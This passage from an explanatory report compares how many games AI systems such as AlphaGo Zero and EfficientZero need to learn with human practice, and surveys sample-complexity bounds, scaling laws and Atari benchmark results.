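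*Psychological perspectives on expertise* describes a study by Gaschler and colleagues, who analysed ten years of tournament results from 1,383 chess players. Exponential curves fitted their improvement better than power laws did. Averages like Howard's can mislead because the average of many exponential curves with different rates can resemble a power law that no individual player follows.

On either curve, extra games eventually stop helping much. ChessBase reports that about two thirds of players with more than 900 rated games become grandmasters, but those who play more than 740 games without gaining the title tend to plateau at a rating of around 2,400. Players who keep winning have more reason to continue, so the first figure does not show that playing 900 games would make most people grandmasters.

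### What a count of games leaves out

Go professionals do much of their training without playing full games. They solve set problems, replay other people's games and review their own with teachers and rivals. They also learn standard openings developed over centuries, while AlphaGo Zero had to find its openings on its own.

The 34 chess masters had spent a mean of 4,325 hours studying alone, about two fifths of their practice, which a count of games would leave out. *The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2008) found that reading books and using databases of games were important for reaching a high level.

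The value of teachers is less clear. In the Argentinian survey, players who had received coaching were rated 168 points higher than uncoached players with the same amount of group practice, but stronger players may be more likely to find a coach. Burgoyne (2019) tested whether formal instruction makes serious study more effective and found no evidence that it does.

Thinking time also varies. In the 2016 match, Lee had two hours for his moves in each game, plus overtime. In a 178-move game, that gave him at least 80 seconds on average for each of his 89 moves, enough to examine many variations. A player probably learns far more from a slow game than from a quick one, but each counts as one game.

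Even if Lee had studied all 160,000 expert games that the original AlphaGo learned from, about 16 a day for 27 years, those and the games he played himself would total 210,000. AlphaGo Zero's three-day total is still 23 times as large. This comparison counts only experience of Go. The section on prior knowledge covers what people bring from the rest of life.

### Counting all the Go ever played

At the opposite extreme, a participant in an online forum discussion of AlphaGo Zero roughly estimated how many games of Go humans have ever played. The participant guessed that a serious player plays two games a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 games, and that 120 million people have ever played, twice the number who play today. That gives about 5.25 trillion games. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million, so on this count it was roughly a million times more efficient than human civilisation.

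This argument has some merit, because AlphaGo Zero had to work out good play from the rules, as humanity once did, whereas a modern professional starts with what earlier players learned. But the calculation assumes that casual players play as many games as serious ones. If the average player plays 1,000 games in a lifetime, the advantage falls from a million to 24,000. Only the two players learned anything from most of those games, and players in different places and centuries had to learn the same lessons again. The forum participant acknowledged this problem of poor communication. A better total would include only games whose lessons reached later players, but nobody knows how many there were.

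Other participants objected to counting games at all. One doubted that a person learns much more from ten games in four hours than from a single game in the same time. Another, who knew other board and card games better than Go, thought that once a player has enough experience to reflect on, the number of games hardly matters, and analysis and deliberate practice matter more. The person who made the calculation replied that problems and game reviews pass on what other people learned by playing.

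That reply is partly right. A good problem often comes from somebody's game, so a player who solves it benefits from experience that a count of the player's own games leaves out. But the player also learns by working out the answer, and other people's games can't replace that effort. The objection about time is harder to answer, because it means that the amount of experience a person gets from a game varies. Counting hours instead would make AlphaGo Zero's three days look short next to a chess master's 11,053 hours, but the program was playing many games at once.

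### Champions are unusually fast learners

Lee was one of the best among tens of millions of Go players, while the 4.9 million figure comes from one run of one design. Comparing the two makes people seem to learn faster than they typically do, because players become champions partly by learning fast.

Chess players can differ greatly in how much experience they need to reach expert level. In the sample of 591 grandmasters, the 15 who later reached the world's top ten had needed a median of 212 rated games to earn the title, compared with 390 for the whole group. Gobet and Ereku (2014), in *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, compared Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, with the next ten players in the rankings. Carlsen had been playing for 18 years and the others for an average of 24.6, yet his rating was about 100 points above their average. Years are a crude measure of practice, and Gobet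 and Ereku did not know the details of Carlsen's training. But he became a grandmaster at 13, about five years after he began to play seriously.

The Argentinian data allow a rough estimate of how much selection could matter. The standard deviation of the hours needed to become a master was 5,538, half the mean. If those hours follow a lognormal distribution (meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve), a one-in-a-million learner needs about a tenth as much practice as the median one. If the same factor applied to Go, a typical person would need 500,000 games to match Lee, and the ratio would drop from 98 to about 10. This estimate extrapolates very far from what 34 people remembered about their practice. Errors in recall exaggerate the spread, and leaving out players who never became masters understates it.

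People who never reach expert level are a bigger problem for the comparison than people who reach it slowly. An ordinary person might never reach the level of a Go champion, because most people would level off far below Lee however many games they played.

Selection also affects the figures for machines. Developers try many designs, publish the ones that work, and rarely include the games used by the failed designs in the total. But other groups that reproduced DeepMind's method also reached superhuman strength, whereas nobody can produce another player as strong as Lee Sedol just by repeating his training.

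However, selection can't explain the gap at the beginner stage. Ordinary people can beat a complete novice after a few games, while AlphaGo Zero needed many thousands of times that number to get past the same stage.

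## Estimating the number of games in advance

Before any training, a developer can estimate how many games a program will need from a mathematical bound or a count of the information in each game. The developer can also train the program for a while and extrapolate its learning curve. Only extrapolation regularly produces usable numbers, and even then a small error in the slope can multiply the estimate several times.

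### Worst-case bounds

Theorists describe a game as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and, for each state, the available actions, their rewards and the probabilities of the states that follow. The minimax sample complexity is the number of samples that the best possible learning method needs on the hardest problem of a given size. For one player, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this number is

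N = S · A · H³ / ε²,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state, and H is the number of decisions in a game. ε is the accepted gap between the learner's average total reward and the best possible one, when each decision can earn between 0 and 1. N counts whole games. Halving ε quadruples N, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

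Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, up to 9 actions and up to 9 moves. With ε at 0.1, the bound is

5,478 × 9 × 9³ / 0.1² ≈ 3.6 billion games.

Other theorists had already proved that no method can guarantee fewer games on every problem of this size. Zhang and colleagues found a method that matches this limit. The bound for UCBVI, an influential algorithm from 2017, has an extra term that grows with the square of the number of states, and with the same figures its guarantee is about 2 trillion games.

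This formula treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. For two players with opposed interests who take turns, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, proved a bound of

N = S · A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²).

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the game's length. Setting 1/(1 − γ) to 9 again gives 3.6 billion samples, but each sample here is a single move, so the total is equivalent to about 400 million games. The learner can also try any move from any position without playing its way there. The bound matches the known limit for one player, so a second player adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed in the worst case.

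*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) proved a bound of H⁴S(A₁ + A₂)/ε² moves for games in which both players move at the same time, where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions available to each player. Earlier bounds either multiplied A₁ by A₂, which makes the bound much larger when both players have many actions, or grew faster with the length of the game.

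The next table shows these bounds and two others for noughts and crosses, with ε at 0.1 and moves converted to games at nine moves per game.

| Assumptions | Bound | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Two players moving at the same time | H⁴S(A₁ + A₂)/ε² moves | 7.2 billion |
| One player, a reward possible at every move | SAH³/ε² games | 3.6 billion |
| Two players taking turns | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) moves | 400 million |
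| One player, a single reward per game | SAH²/ε² games | 400 million |
| One player, no randomness | SAH moves | 49,000 |

The single-reward row uses a refinement by Zhang and colleagues that replaces one factor of H with the best achievable average reward. That average can't exceed 1 in a game whose only reward is at most 1 and comes at the end. The last row uses a bound cited in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023). If the opponent always replies in the same way, the learner needs to try each action in each position only once, and each attempt takes at most one game.

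The largest and smallest estimates differ by a factor of about 146,000, even though the game is very simple. Simple learners usually need fewer games than any of these estimates. By the usual account, a machine that Donald Michie built in 1961 from about 300 matchboxes and some coloured beads learned to hold its own against him in roughly 220 games. A basic program that stores a value for every position typically plays well after some tens of thousands of games against itself. Holding its own against one opponent was an easier test for Michie's machine than a guarantee of near-perfect play would have been, but that can't fully explain why the estimate of 3.6 billion games is 16 million times higher than 220.

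Most of the gap exists because the bound covers the hardest possible problem with 5,478 states. In that problem, moves have random consequences, good and bad actions differ by barely detectable amounts, and experience in one state doesn't help in any other. Noughts and crosses is much easier because each move has a predictable result, many positions are rotations or reflections of each other, and a competent player never reaches most of the rest. The bound also includes the experience needed to discover the rules. A program that already has the rules can work out perfect play by searching every line, without any training games.

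The bound is useless for Go. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and with 361 actions, 178 moves and the same ε, the one-player formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁸¹ games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million, so the estimate is too high by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁵. The theorem is still true, because some decision problem of that size would take that many games. Go takes far fewer because similar positions often call for similar moves, so a neural network can apply what it learns from one position to others. Any bound proportional to the number of states will also be far too high to be useful for a game with more positions than anyone could visit.

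### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a formula to predict how many samples learning algorithms need in practice. They assembled 155 short one-player problems, none involving chance, from Atari games, Procgen (video games with generated levels) and MiniGrid (small grid worlds). They listed every state of each problem, sometimes tens of millions, so that they could calculate perfect play and compare different bounds. Then they trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each problem.

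PPO tended to solve the problems that a simple player could play perfectly. This player knows how much reward each action would bring on average if every later action were random, and always picks the action with the highest average. PPO solved 80 of the 104 problems where this player would play perfectly, and only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon turns this observation into a measure of difficulty. Imagine a simple learner that, at each decision, tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it finishes the game m times with random actions and averages the rewards. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next decision. With T decisions in a game and A actions at each, the total number of steps is

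T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^H*, where H* = k + log_A(m).

H* is the effective horizon at the k that makes it smallest. For example, if a game has 50 decisions with three actions each, and the learner needs to look one action ahead and play 27 random continuations, then H* is 1 + log₃ 27 = 4, and the learner needs 50² × 3⁴ = 202,500 steps. Searching all 50 decisions exhaustively would take more than 10²⁴ steps.

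The effective horizon can be short even when every reward arrives at the end of the game, because the learner can recognise good early moves if they raise the average result of random play. Learning is hard when only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. Random play almost never finds that sequence, so the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

For the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which lowers the figure to about 180 million steps. That is still more than 100 times too high for a forecast, since PPO and DQN both solved the problem in under 1.5 million steps.

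Their results are similar over all the problems PPO solved. In this table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictor put the problems in exactly the right order of difficulty.

| Predictor of the steps PPO needed | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 72 billion-fold |
| States × actions × decisions | 0.26 | 20-fold |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31-fold |
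| Steps that DQN needed | 0.77 | 2.3-fold |

The effective horizon ranks the problems well, but its estimates are typically off by one or two orders of magnitude. Multiplying states by actions and decisions gives slightly closer estimates but is almost no help in ranking the problems. The last row is the most useful for a developer, because training a different algorithm on the same problem gave a far better estimate than any formula did.

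Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to problems with randomness. They modified the same 155 problems so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. The original learner solved only 26 of these, because it memorises a fixed sequence of actions and can't react to unexpected events. A new version that uses a neural network to estimate the results of random play solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. On the problems that both it and PPO solved, the new version typically needed about 1.4 times as many steps as PPO. This is good evidence that the effective horizon partly explains why these algorithms work. But they had to run the learner repeatedly on each problem to find the best k and m, so this version can't replace a training run either.

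There is no practical way to calculate the effective horizon for a game like Go. The exact calculation needs a complete table of states, and anyone with such a table could compute perfect play from it. The measure also leaves out generalisation, a neural network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, which is probably the main reason that programs can learn Go at all. The tests used only one-player problems, whereas in self-play the opponent keeps improving, and it isn't clear how well random continuations would predict the result of a game between strong players.

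### Counting information

A different approach is to ask how much a learner can possibly find out from one game. If a player wins with probability p, the result provides an average of

h(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when both sides are equally likely to win. If the favourite wins 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

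The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games carried at most one bit each, or about 0.6 megabytes in total, roughly the size of a small photograph. The results of Lee Sedol's estimated 50,000 games would fit into about 6 kilobytes.

In principle, a learner needs I bits of information to identify one strategy among 2ᴵ equally likely candidates. Each win or loss provides at most one bit, so a learner that learns only from wins and losses needs at least I games.

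The game results alone seem to contain too little information to have trained AlphaGo Zero's network. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) estimates that the network of ELF OpenGo, which has a similar design, has roughly 20 million parameters. If AlphaGo Zero's network was about that size, the game results from its three-day run provided about a quarter of a bit per parameter.

Search supplied most of the rest by giving the network a target for each of a game's roughly 178 moves. Which of 361 points the search ranked highest can convey up to log₂(361), or about 8.5 bits, so the move targets can hold about 1,500 bits per game and about 0.9 gigabytes over the three-day run. These are upper limits, because the network could already predict many of the moves and successive positions have similar targets. A deeper search improves the targets without adding any games.

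The extra bits come from the rules, which the program already has, and the search works out some of their consequences. The results of the self-play games also come from the rules, since those games were simulated from them. The results were informative only because the network couldn't predict them. A program that knows the rules therefore has no minimum number of games, since enough computing could replace all of them.

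The number of bits in a game is also a poor guide to how many games a better training method will save. Predicting the owner of every point gives KataGo up to 361 extra bits per game, but Wu's figures show that all of his techniques together reduced the number of games needed only 3- to 10-fold compared with Leela Zero. If the reduction had been proportional to the extra bits, KataGo would have needed hundreds of times fewer games. Neighbouring points usually have the same owner, so much of the extra information is redundant. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe strong play at Go, so we also can't estimate the number of games by dividing that total by the bits per game.

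### Extrapolating a learning curve

Developers can avoid these theoretical problems by training a system for a while and extending the trend. Suppose that a system's rating rises by g Elo points each time its number of games doubles. If it is D points short of the target after N₀ games, the total it needs is

N = N₀ · 2^(D/g).

A system that is 700 points short of expert level after one million games and gains 100 points per doubling needs seven more doublings, or 128 million games. If the actual gain is 20% smaller, at 80 points per doubling, it needs 8.75 doublings, or about 430 million games, which is more than three times the first estimate.

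| Gain per doubling | Games needed if 200 points short | Games needed if 700 points short |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Elo | 4 million | 128 million |
| 80 Elo | 5.7 million | 430 million |
| 60 Elo | 10 million | 3.3 billion |

The error in the estimate grows with the distance to the target. For a system 200 points short, these slopes give estimates of between 4 and 10 million games, which is precise enough for planning. For a system 700 points short, the highest estimate is 25 times the lowest.

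The formula also assumes that the gain per doubling stays constant. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show what this means for playing strength. Give each player a strength s, so that player i's expected score against player j is sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). The Elo rating is then 400 · log₁₀(s) plus a constant. If strength grows as a power of some resource X,

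s ∝ X^α,

then the rating rises by 400 · α · log₁₀(2), or about 120α points, each time X doubles. X can be the number of games, the amount of computing or the size of the network. Most published results use computing, and a slope for computing can't simply be used for games.

### Scaling laws for board games

In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones chose the game because its rules stay the same on a board of any size, which let him test whether results on small boards, which take less compute, predict results on larger ones. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style systems on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions at various stages of training, and rated them in about 700 million matches. An existing program plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, so he could measure every rating as a distance from perfect play.

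The best rating for a given amount of computing rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, or 150 points per doubling. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven, so an 11 × 11 board would need 49 times as much as a 9 × 9 board. Perfect play at 9 × 9 took just under three hours on one graphics processor, so 11 × 11 might take about six days. When Jones fitted the trend to small boards only, it predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank rapidly as he added board sizes.

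Jones's law predicts computing, and the number of games could follow a very different trend. After preliminary tests, he set separate limits on computing and samples for each board size. From the smallest board to the largest, he raised the limit on computing 100,000-fold but the limit on samples only fivefold, from 400 million to 2 billion. These limits don't measure what the systems needed, but most of the additional computing clearly went into larger networks, so multiplying the number of games by seven for each increase in board size would be a serious mistake.

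Jones's results also illustrate uncertainty in the slope. To check his ratings, he rated the same trained systems again by playing each one against a single top-rated opponent instead of against all the others. The fitted slope changed from 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in computing. For a system 700 points short of its target, the first slope means 24 times as much computing and the second means 15 times.

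Neumann and Gros did a similar study with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players line up tokens on a board that they rotate as they play. They trained each system six times from different random starts. In both games, strength grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.55. This is about 66 Elo points per doubling of compute, less than half of Jones's slope for Hex. They could not explain the difference but suggested that the games or the design of the networks might be responsible.

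They also mention a system that learned to play football with simulated humanoid bodies, whose results suggest an exponent of roughly 0.5. This exponent is for frames of experience, so it applies to samples. The next table shows how much more of each resource a system would need to gain 700 points at these rates.

| Study | Task | Resource | Elo per doubling | Increase needed for 700 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
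| Jones | Hex | Computing | 150 | 25-fold |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | Computing | 66 | 1,500-fold |
| Football system cited by Neumann and Gros | Simulated football | Samples | 60 | 3,200-fold |

A developer who used the Hex slope for Connect Four would underestimate the computing needed by a factor of about 60. The slope has to come from the game itself, or at least from a smaller version of it.

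Neumann and Gros found that larger networks reached higher ratings than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions, so a curve from a small trial network will probably overestimate how many games a large one needs. In their data, the best network size grew as computing to the power of about 0.62. Most of the computing goes into running the network during self-play, so the number of positions should grow as computing to the power of about 0.38. With ten times the computing, the best network would then be about four times as large and train on only about 2.4 times as many positions.

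Their trend also implies that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small for the amount of computing DeepMind used. If so, larger networks might have reached the same strength in fewer games. This extrapolates a very long way from two small board games and a simpler type of network, so it is only weak evidence that the 4.9 million games were avoidable.

Neither law can hold forever. In Connect Four, the trend stops when the systems get within about ten points of perfect play. In Hex, ratings follow an S-shaped curve, and the computing needed before a system starts to improve on random play grows fourfold with each step up in board size. A developer who measures the slope too early could conclude that the system isn't learning, while measuring it in the steep middle will miss the levelling off, which in Hex can happen well below perfect play if the network is too small.

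### Video games and language models

One-player video games have no Elo rating, and their scores often rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a space shooter, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by measuring performance in units of computing. An agent's "intrinsic performance" I is the least computing that any network in the same family needs to reach the same score. They found that

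I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where N is now the size of the network and E is the number of interactions with the game. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Better performance makes the left side smaller. The first term on the right is the part of the shortfall caused by a limited network, and the second is the part caused by limited experience.

This law covers both samples and compute, because training compute is proportional to N times E. Suppose that after one million interactions the network term is 0.2, the experience term is 0.3 and α_E is 0.5. Lowering the total from 0.5 to 0.35 requires halving the experience term, which takes 4 million interactions. Lowering the total to 0.21 requires shrinking the experience term 30-fold, which takes 900 million. More experience can't bring the total below 0.2 unless the developer also enlarges the network.

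Hilton and colleagues tested the law on three Procgen games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and an artificial task of labelling handwritten digits. In Dota 2, the best network size grew as compute to the power of about 0.76, so ten times the compute called for only 1.7 times as many interactions. In the Procgen games, the exponent ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, and the same increase called for 2.2 to 4 times as many.

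The digit task made it possible to vary the feedback delay without changing anything else. The agent received a reward immediately after each label, but the training method also credited that reward to earlier, unrelated labels. Lengthening this artificial horizon added noise that the agent had to average out. This mostly changed the coefficient in the relationship between compute and the best network size, and left the exponent about the same. If that holds for real tasks, a delay multiplies the compute needed for training by a constant factor without changing how quickly it grows.

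That condition is doubtful. The exponent for experience seemed to fall as the horizon grew, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to runs that were too short. They also took measurements at different points of the same training run instead of tuning a separate run for each budget, so they consider all of their exponents uncertain. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), which trains language-model agents on tasks with many turns, omits the word "mostly" when it cites the result to support adjusting the number of turns to the agent's ability. An experiment with independent handwritten digits is rather weak evidence for doing that.

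Intrinsic performance is also hard to use for forecasting, because to apply the law to a particular score, a developer has to know how much computation that score requires, and nobody knows this for a score that no system has reached. The law is therefore better for dividing a budget between network size and experience than for predicting when a system will become an expert.

Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied agents that learn the value of each action and reuse stored experience, mostly on simulated robots. They fitted the trade-off between learning updates and samples in small runs, then used it to predict how many samples and how much computing larger runs would need. Their method therefore treats the number of samples as partly the designer's choice.

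Work on language models has concentrated on the amount of computing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to the success rate of models during reinforcement learning. They successfully predicted a run's performance up to 100,000 hours of processor time from its early part. Unlike the simple Elo formula, which assumes a constant gain per doubling, an S-shaped curve has a ceiling. Some of their training methods had lower ceilings than others, and no amount of additional computing would make up the difference.

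### When the ranking of algorithms changes

Developers often use small experiments to choose an algorithm before they pay for a large run. This works only if the algorithm that is best after a few games is still the best after many. Suppose that system A leads system B by 100 Elo points after a trial of one million games, but each doubling of the number of games adds 80 points to A's rating and 100 to B's. B catches up after five doublings, at 32 million games. If the target is 700 points above B's rating in the trial, B needs 128 million games and A needs about 181 million.

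In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (AAAI 2026), Korkmaz found a reversal of this kind in Atari games. Of the algorithms she considered, the best after 200 million frames of training learn the whole distribution of scores that might follow an action. Dueling, an older method from 2016, learns only the average, which it splits into the value of the current situation and the advantage of each action. Researchers who worked with small amounts of experience generally compared their new algorithms with the distribution-learning ones, because they assumed that the leaders at 200 million frames would also lead at 100,000 decisions.

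Korkmaz trained seven established algorithms with the smaller budget. Dueling had the highest median human-normalised score, at 23%. C51, a distribution-learning method, was second with 9%, and IQN, a more elaborate method of the same type, had 5%.

The choice of comparison inflated at least one published improvement. DrQ adds altered copies of the game's images to dueling, and its designers reported that it scored 82% better than a sample-efficient version of a distribution-learning method. Korkmaz puts DrQ's advantage over plain dueling at 11%. Dueling was 15% better than a later re-implementation of DrQ.

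She also gives a theoretical reason for such reversals. In a simplified setting, after K games the average shortfall from the best possible play is roughly proportional to

d/√K + √d · I,

where d is the number of features the learner uses and I (not the intrinsic performance of the earlier formula) is the error that remains because those features can't represent the game exactly. A learner with more features has more to estimate, so its first term is larger. But it can represent the game more accurately, so its second term can be smaller.

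For example, a small learner might have 10 features and an error of 0.03, and a large one 40 features and an error of 0.005. After 10,000 games, the small learner's shortfall is 0.19 and the large one's is 0.43. After a million games, the shortfalls are 0.10 and 0.07. The large learner overtakes the small one at about 225,000 games, but a developer who had tested only up to 10,000 could not tell this from the small learner's results.

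The Atari evidence for a reversal is weaker on the mean score than on the median. Dueling comes third by the mean, with 29%, behind Double Q-learning with 32% and C51 with 31%. All of these agents were far below human level on most games, so the results don't show how often rankings change near expert strength. But they do show that a ranking from a short trial is unreliable. A developer choosing between two algorithms should run both long enough to estimate their slopes, and should be most careful when the lower-scoring one is improving faster.

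## Atari: reaching human scores in two hours of play

Atari games allow a more direct comparison between machines and people than Go does, because the human players' practice time is known. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN needed about 38 days of play per game to come close to a human tester's score on a typical game. In late 2021, EfficientZero did this with less than two hours of play, about as much practice as the tester had. Both results describe a set of games as a whole, and each program still scored well below the tester on many of them.

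### Why Atari, and how good the human player was

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console through one interface. Every game gives a learning program the same kind of screen image, accepts the same joystick actions and keeps its own score. Researchers can therefore test one program on many games without redesigning it.

DeepMind added a human reference in its work on DQN by having a professional games tester practise each game for about two hours before recording scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists these scores, which researchers still use. In Breakout, the tester averaged 30.5 points and random play 1.7. EfficientZero later averaged 414.1, so its human-normalised score is

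(414.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.3, or about 1,430%.

In Frostbite, it averaged 296.3, while the tester averaged 4,334.7 and random play 65.2. That gives a score of only 5%.

The tester is a weak standard for expert play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average human world record at about 123,000% on this scale. A few games with almost unlimited scores probably account for much of that average, but even in Pong the tester scored only 14.6 out of a possible 21 points. "Human level" in Atari therefore means what a competent player can do after an afternoon's practice. This is less of a problem for measuring sample efficiency, because the tester had little practice, but we can't use these scores to judge how people and machines would compare after a thousand hours each.

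### From DQN to all 57 games

DQN's network looks at recent screen images and estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. If the agent takes an action, earns a reward r and sees a new screen s′, training moves its estimate for that action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s′, a′) is the network's current estimate for action a′ on the new screen, the maximum is over all possible actions, and γ is the discount factor. Training adjusts each estimate using the one after it, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the game. DQN stores its experience and trains on random batches of it, making one update for every four decisions.

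After 38.6 days of play per game, DQN had a mean score of 220% and a median of 96% on the 26 games that researchers later chose for the two-hour test, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*.

Lake and colleagues used Frostbite to show that these averages can hide weak results on individual games. The player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding dangerous animals. People understand the aim within minutes, but DQN scored less than a tenth of the tester's result after about 500 times as much play. Later programs have narrowed this gap considerably. BBF, an agent from 2023, scores 54% on Frostbite after two hours of play.

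In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human reference on all 57 standard games. In some of these, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Agent57 trains a range of policies, some of which earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and learns which ones to use in each game. *GDI* (2021) says that Agent57 needed tens of years of play. DeepMind's MEME beat the reference on all 57 games in 2022 with about a 200th as much play, or two to three months per game. That is still longer than DQN's 38.6 days, but MEME also had to master the hardest games.

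### The two-hour test

Kaiser and colleagues introduced the two-hour test, Atari 100k, in 2019 and chose 26 games for it. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox explain in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) that these games don't require advanced exploration or memory. The test therefore leaves out many of the games that made Agent57 need so much training, and a good result on it is little evidence of how well a system would play them.

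Kaiser's group also presented SimPLe, which practises inside a world model that predicts the game's next images. Its mean score was 44% and its median was 14%. Other researchers soon showed that Rainbow, a 2017 improvement on DQN, could do about as well if it updated its network more often. Dorner (2021) says in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* that this kind of tuning cut the samples Rainbow needed by more than a factor of ten. Part of the early progress on the test therefore came from researchers starting to tune for small amounts of play rather than from new ideas about learning.

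SPR, from 2020, added a second task, in which the network predicts its own later summaries of the screen. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* lists SPR with a mean of 70% and a median of 42%, but *Bigger, Better, Faster* gives 62% and 40%, based on 100 training runs per game. The difference is much larger on one game, Up'n Down, where SPR's average falls from 28,139 points (247% of the human reference) in the earlier table to 10,859 (93%) in the later one.

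Differences in testing might explain some of this, but luck can strongly affect an average of a few runs. Agarwal and colleagues criticized Atari research for this problem in 2021 and recommended reporting the uncertainty in every total and using the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Many later papers follow this advice, though they often use only five runs per game.

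### How EfficientZero learns from so little play

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and runs a tree search inside it. One network turns the screen into a compact internal state, and another predicts the next state and reward for each action. With two hours of play, MuZero had a mean human-normalized score of 56% and a median of 23%. EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero to learn more from the same amount of play.

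EfficientZero learns a better model of the game than MuZero does. MuZero trains its model only on rewards, values and chosen moves, which provide little information when rewards are rare. EfficientZero also trains its model to predict the state it will compute from the next screen. Each state contains at least several hundred numbers, so every step provides much more to learn from than a single reward.

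**Predicting total reward.** If the ball in Pong is heading past the paddle, it's easy to predict that the player will lose a point but hard to predict the exact frame. MuZero predicts each reward separately, and its errors add up as it looks further ahead. EfficientZero predicts the sum of rewards over the next few steps, so a small error in timing matters much less.

**Correcting old experience.** An agent with little data has to keep reusing games from when it played badly. The rewards in those games underestimate what it could now achieve from the same positions. EfficientZero therefore trains its value estimates towards

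z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γ^(l−1) · u_(l−1) + γ^l · V.

The u terms are recorded rewards, and V is the value that a new search with the current policy finds for the state l steps later. l is smaller for older recordings, so EfficientZero relies less on its old moves.

The developers removed each change in turn to see how much it contributed.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
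| Without the correction for old experience | 147% | 84% |
| Without the prediction of total reward | 148% | 55% |
| Without the comparison of predicted and actual states | 88% | 34% |

Removing any one of EfficientZero's improvements brings its median score below the human reference, and the improved model of the game clearly matters most. These scores come from three runs per game, so the smaller differences are less certain. The paper's text gives slightly different overall scores, 190% and 116%, but EfficientZero is above the reference in both versions.

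The mean overstates how well EfficientZero plays most games. Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing provide half of the 26-game total, and without Breakout the mean would be 145%. The median is less sensitive to such extremes, but it averages only the two middle scores, Pong and Q\*bert, so it would still be 109% if EfficientZero scored nothing on its 12 worst games. EfficientZero beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games and scored 0.1% on Private Eye.

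### How BBF reached a similar level without a model

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") reached a similar level in 2023 without searching or practising in a learned model. It descends from DQN and SPR. Its designers wanted a larger network, but enlarging the network of its predecessor, SR-SPR, without other changes made the results worse, so they had to change several parts of the training process together.

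BBF's network has 15 layers, compared with five in DQN, and each layer is four times the usual width. BBF makes eight learning updates per decision, 32 times as many as DQN. Reusing data this much can cause the network to fit its early games too closely and then struggle to learn from later ones.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another risk of this kind of learning. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises its estimate for that action on the next screen, which looks very similar. That second estimate is part of the training target for the first, so the first rises again. If the agent kept training on that one experience, a reward r could inflate the estimate to r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.997, that is about 333 times the reward.

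BBF limits overfitting by partly resetting its network every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play. It replaces the weights in the final layers with random values and moves those in the earlier layers halfway towards random values. BBF keeps its stored experience, so the network can relearn quickly from all the play so far. It also applies weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

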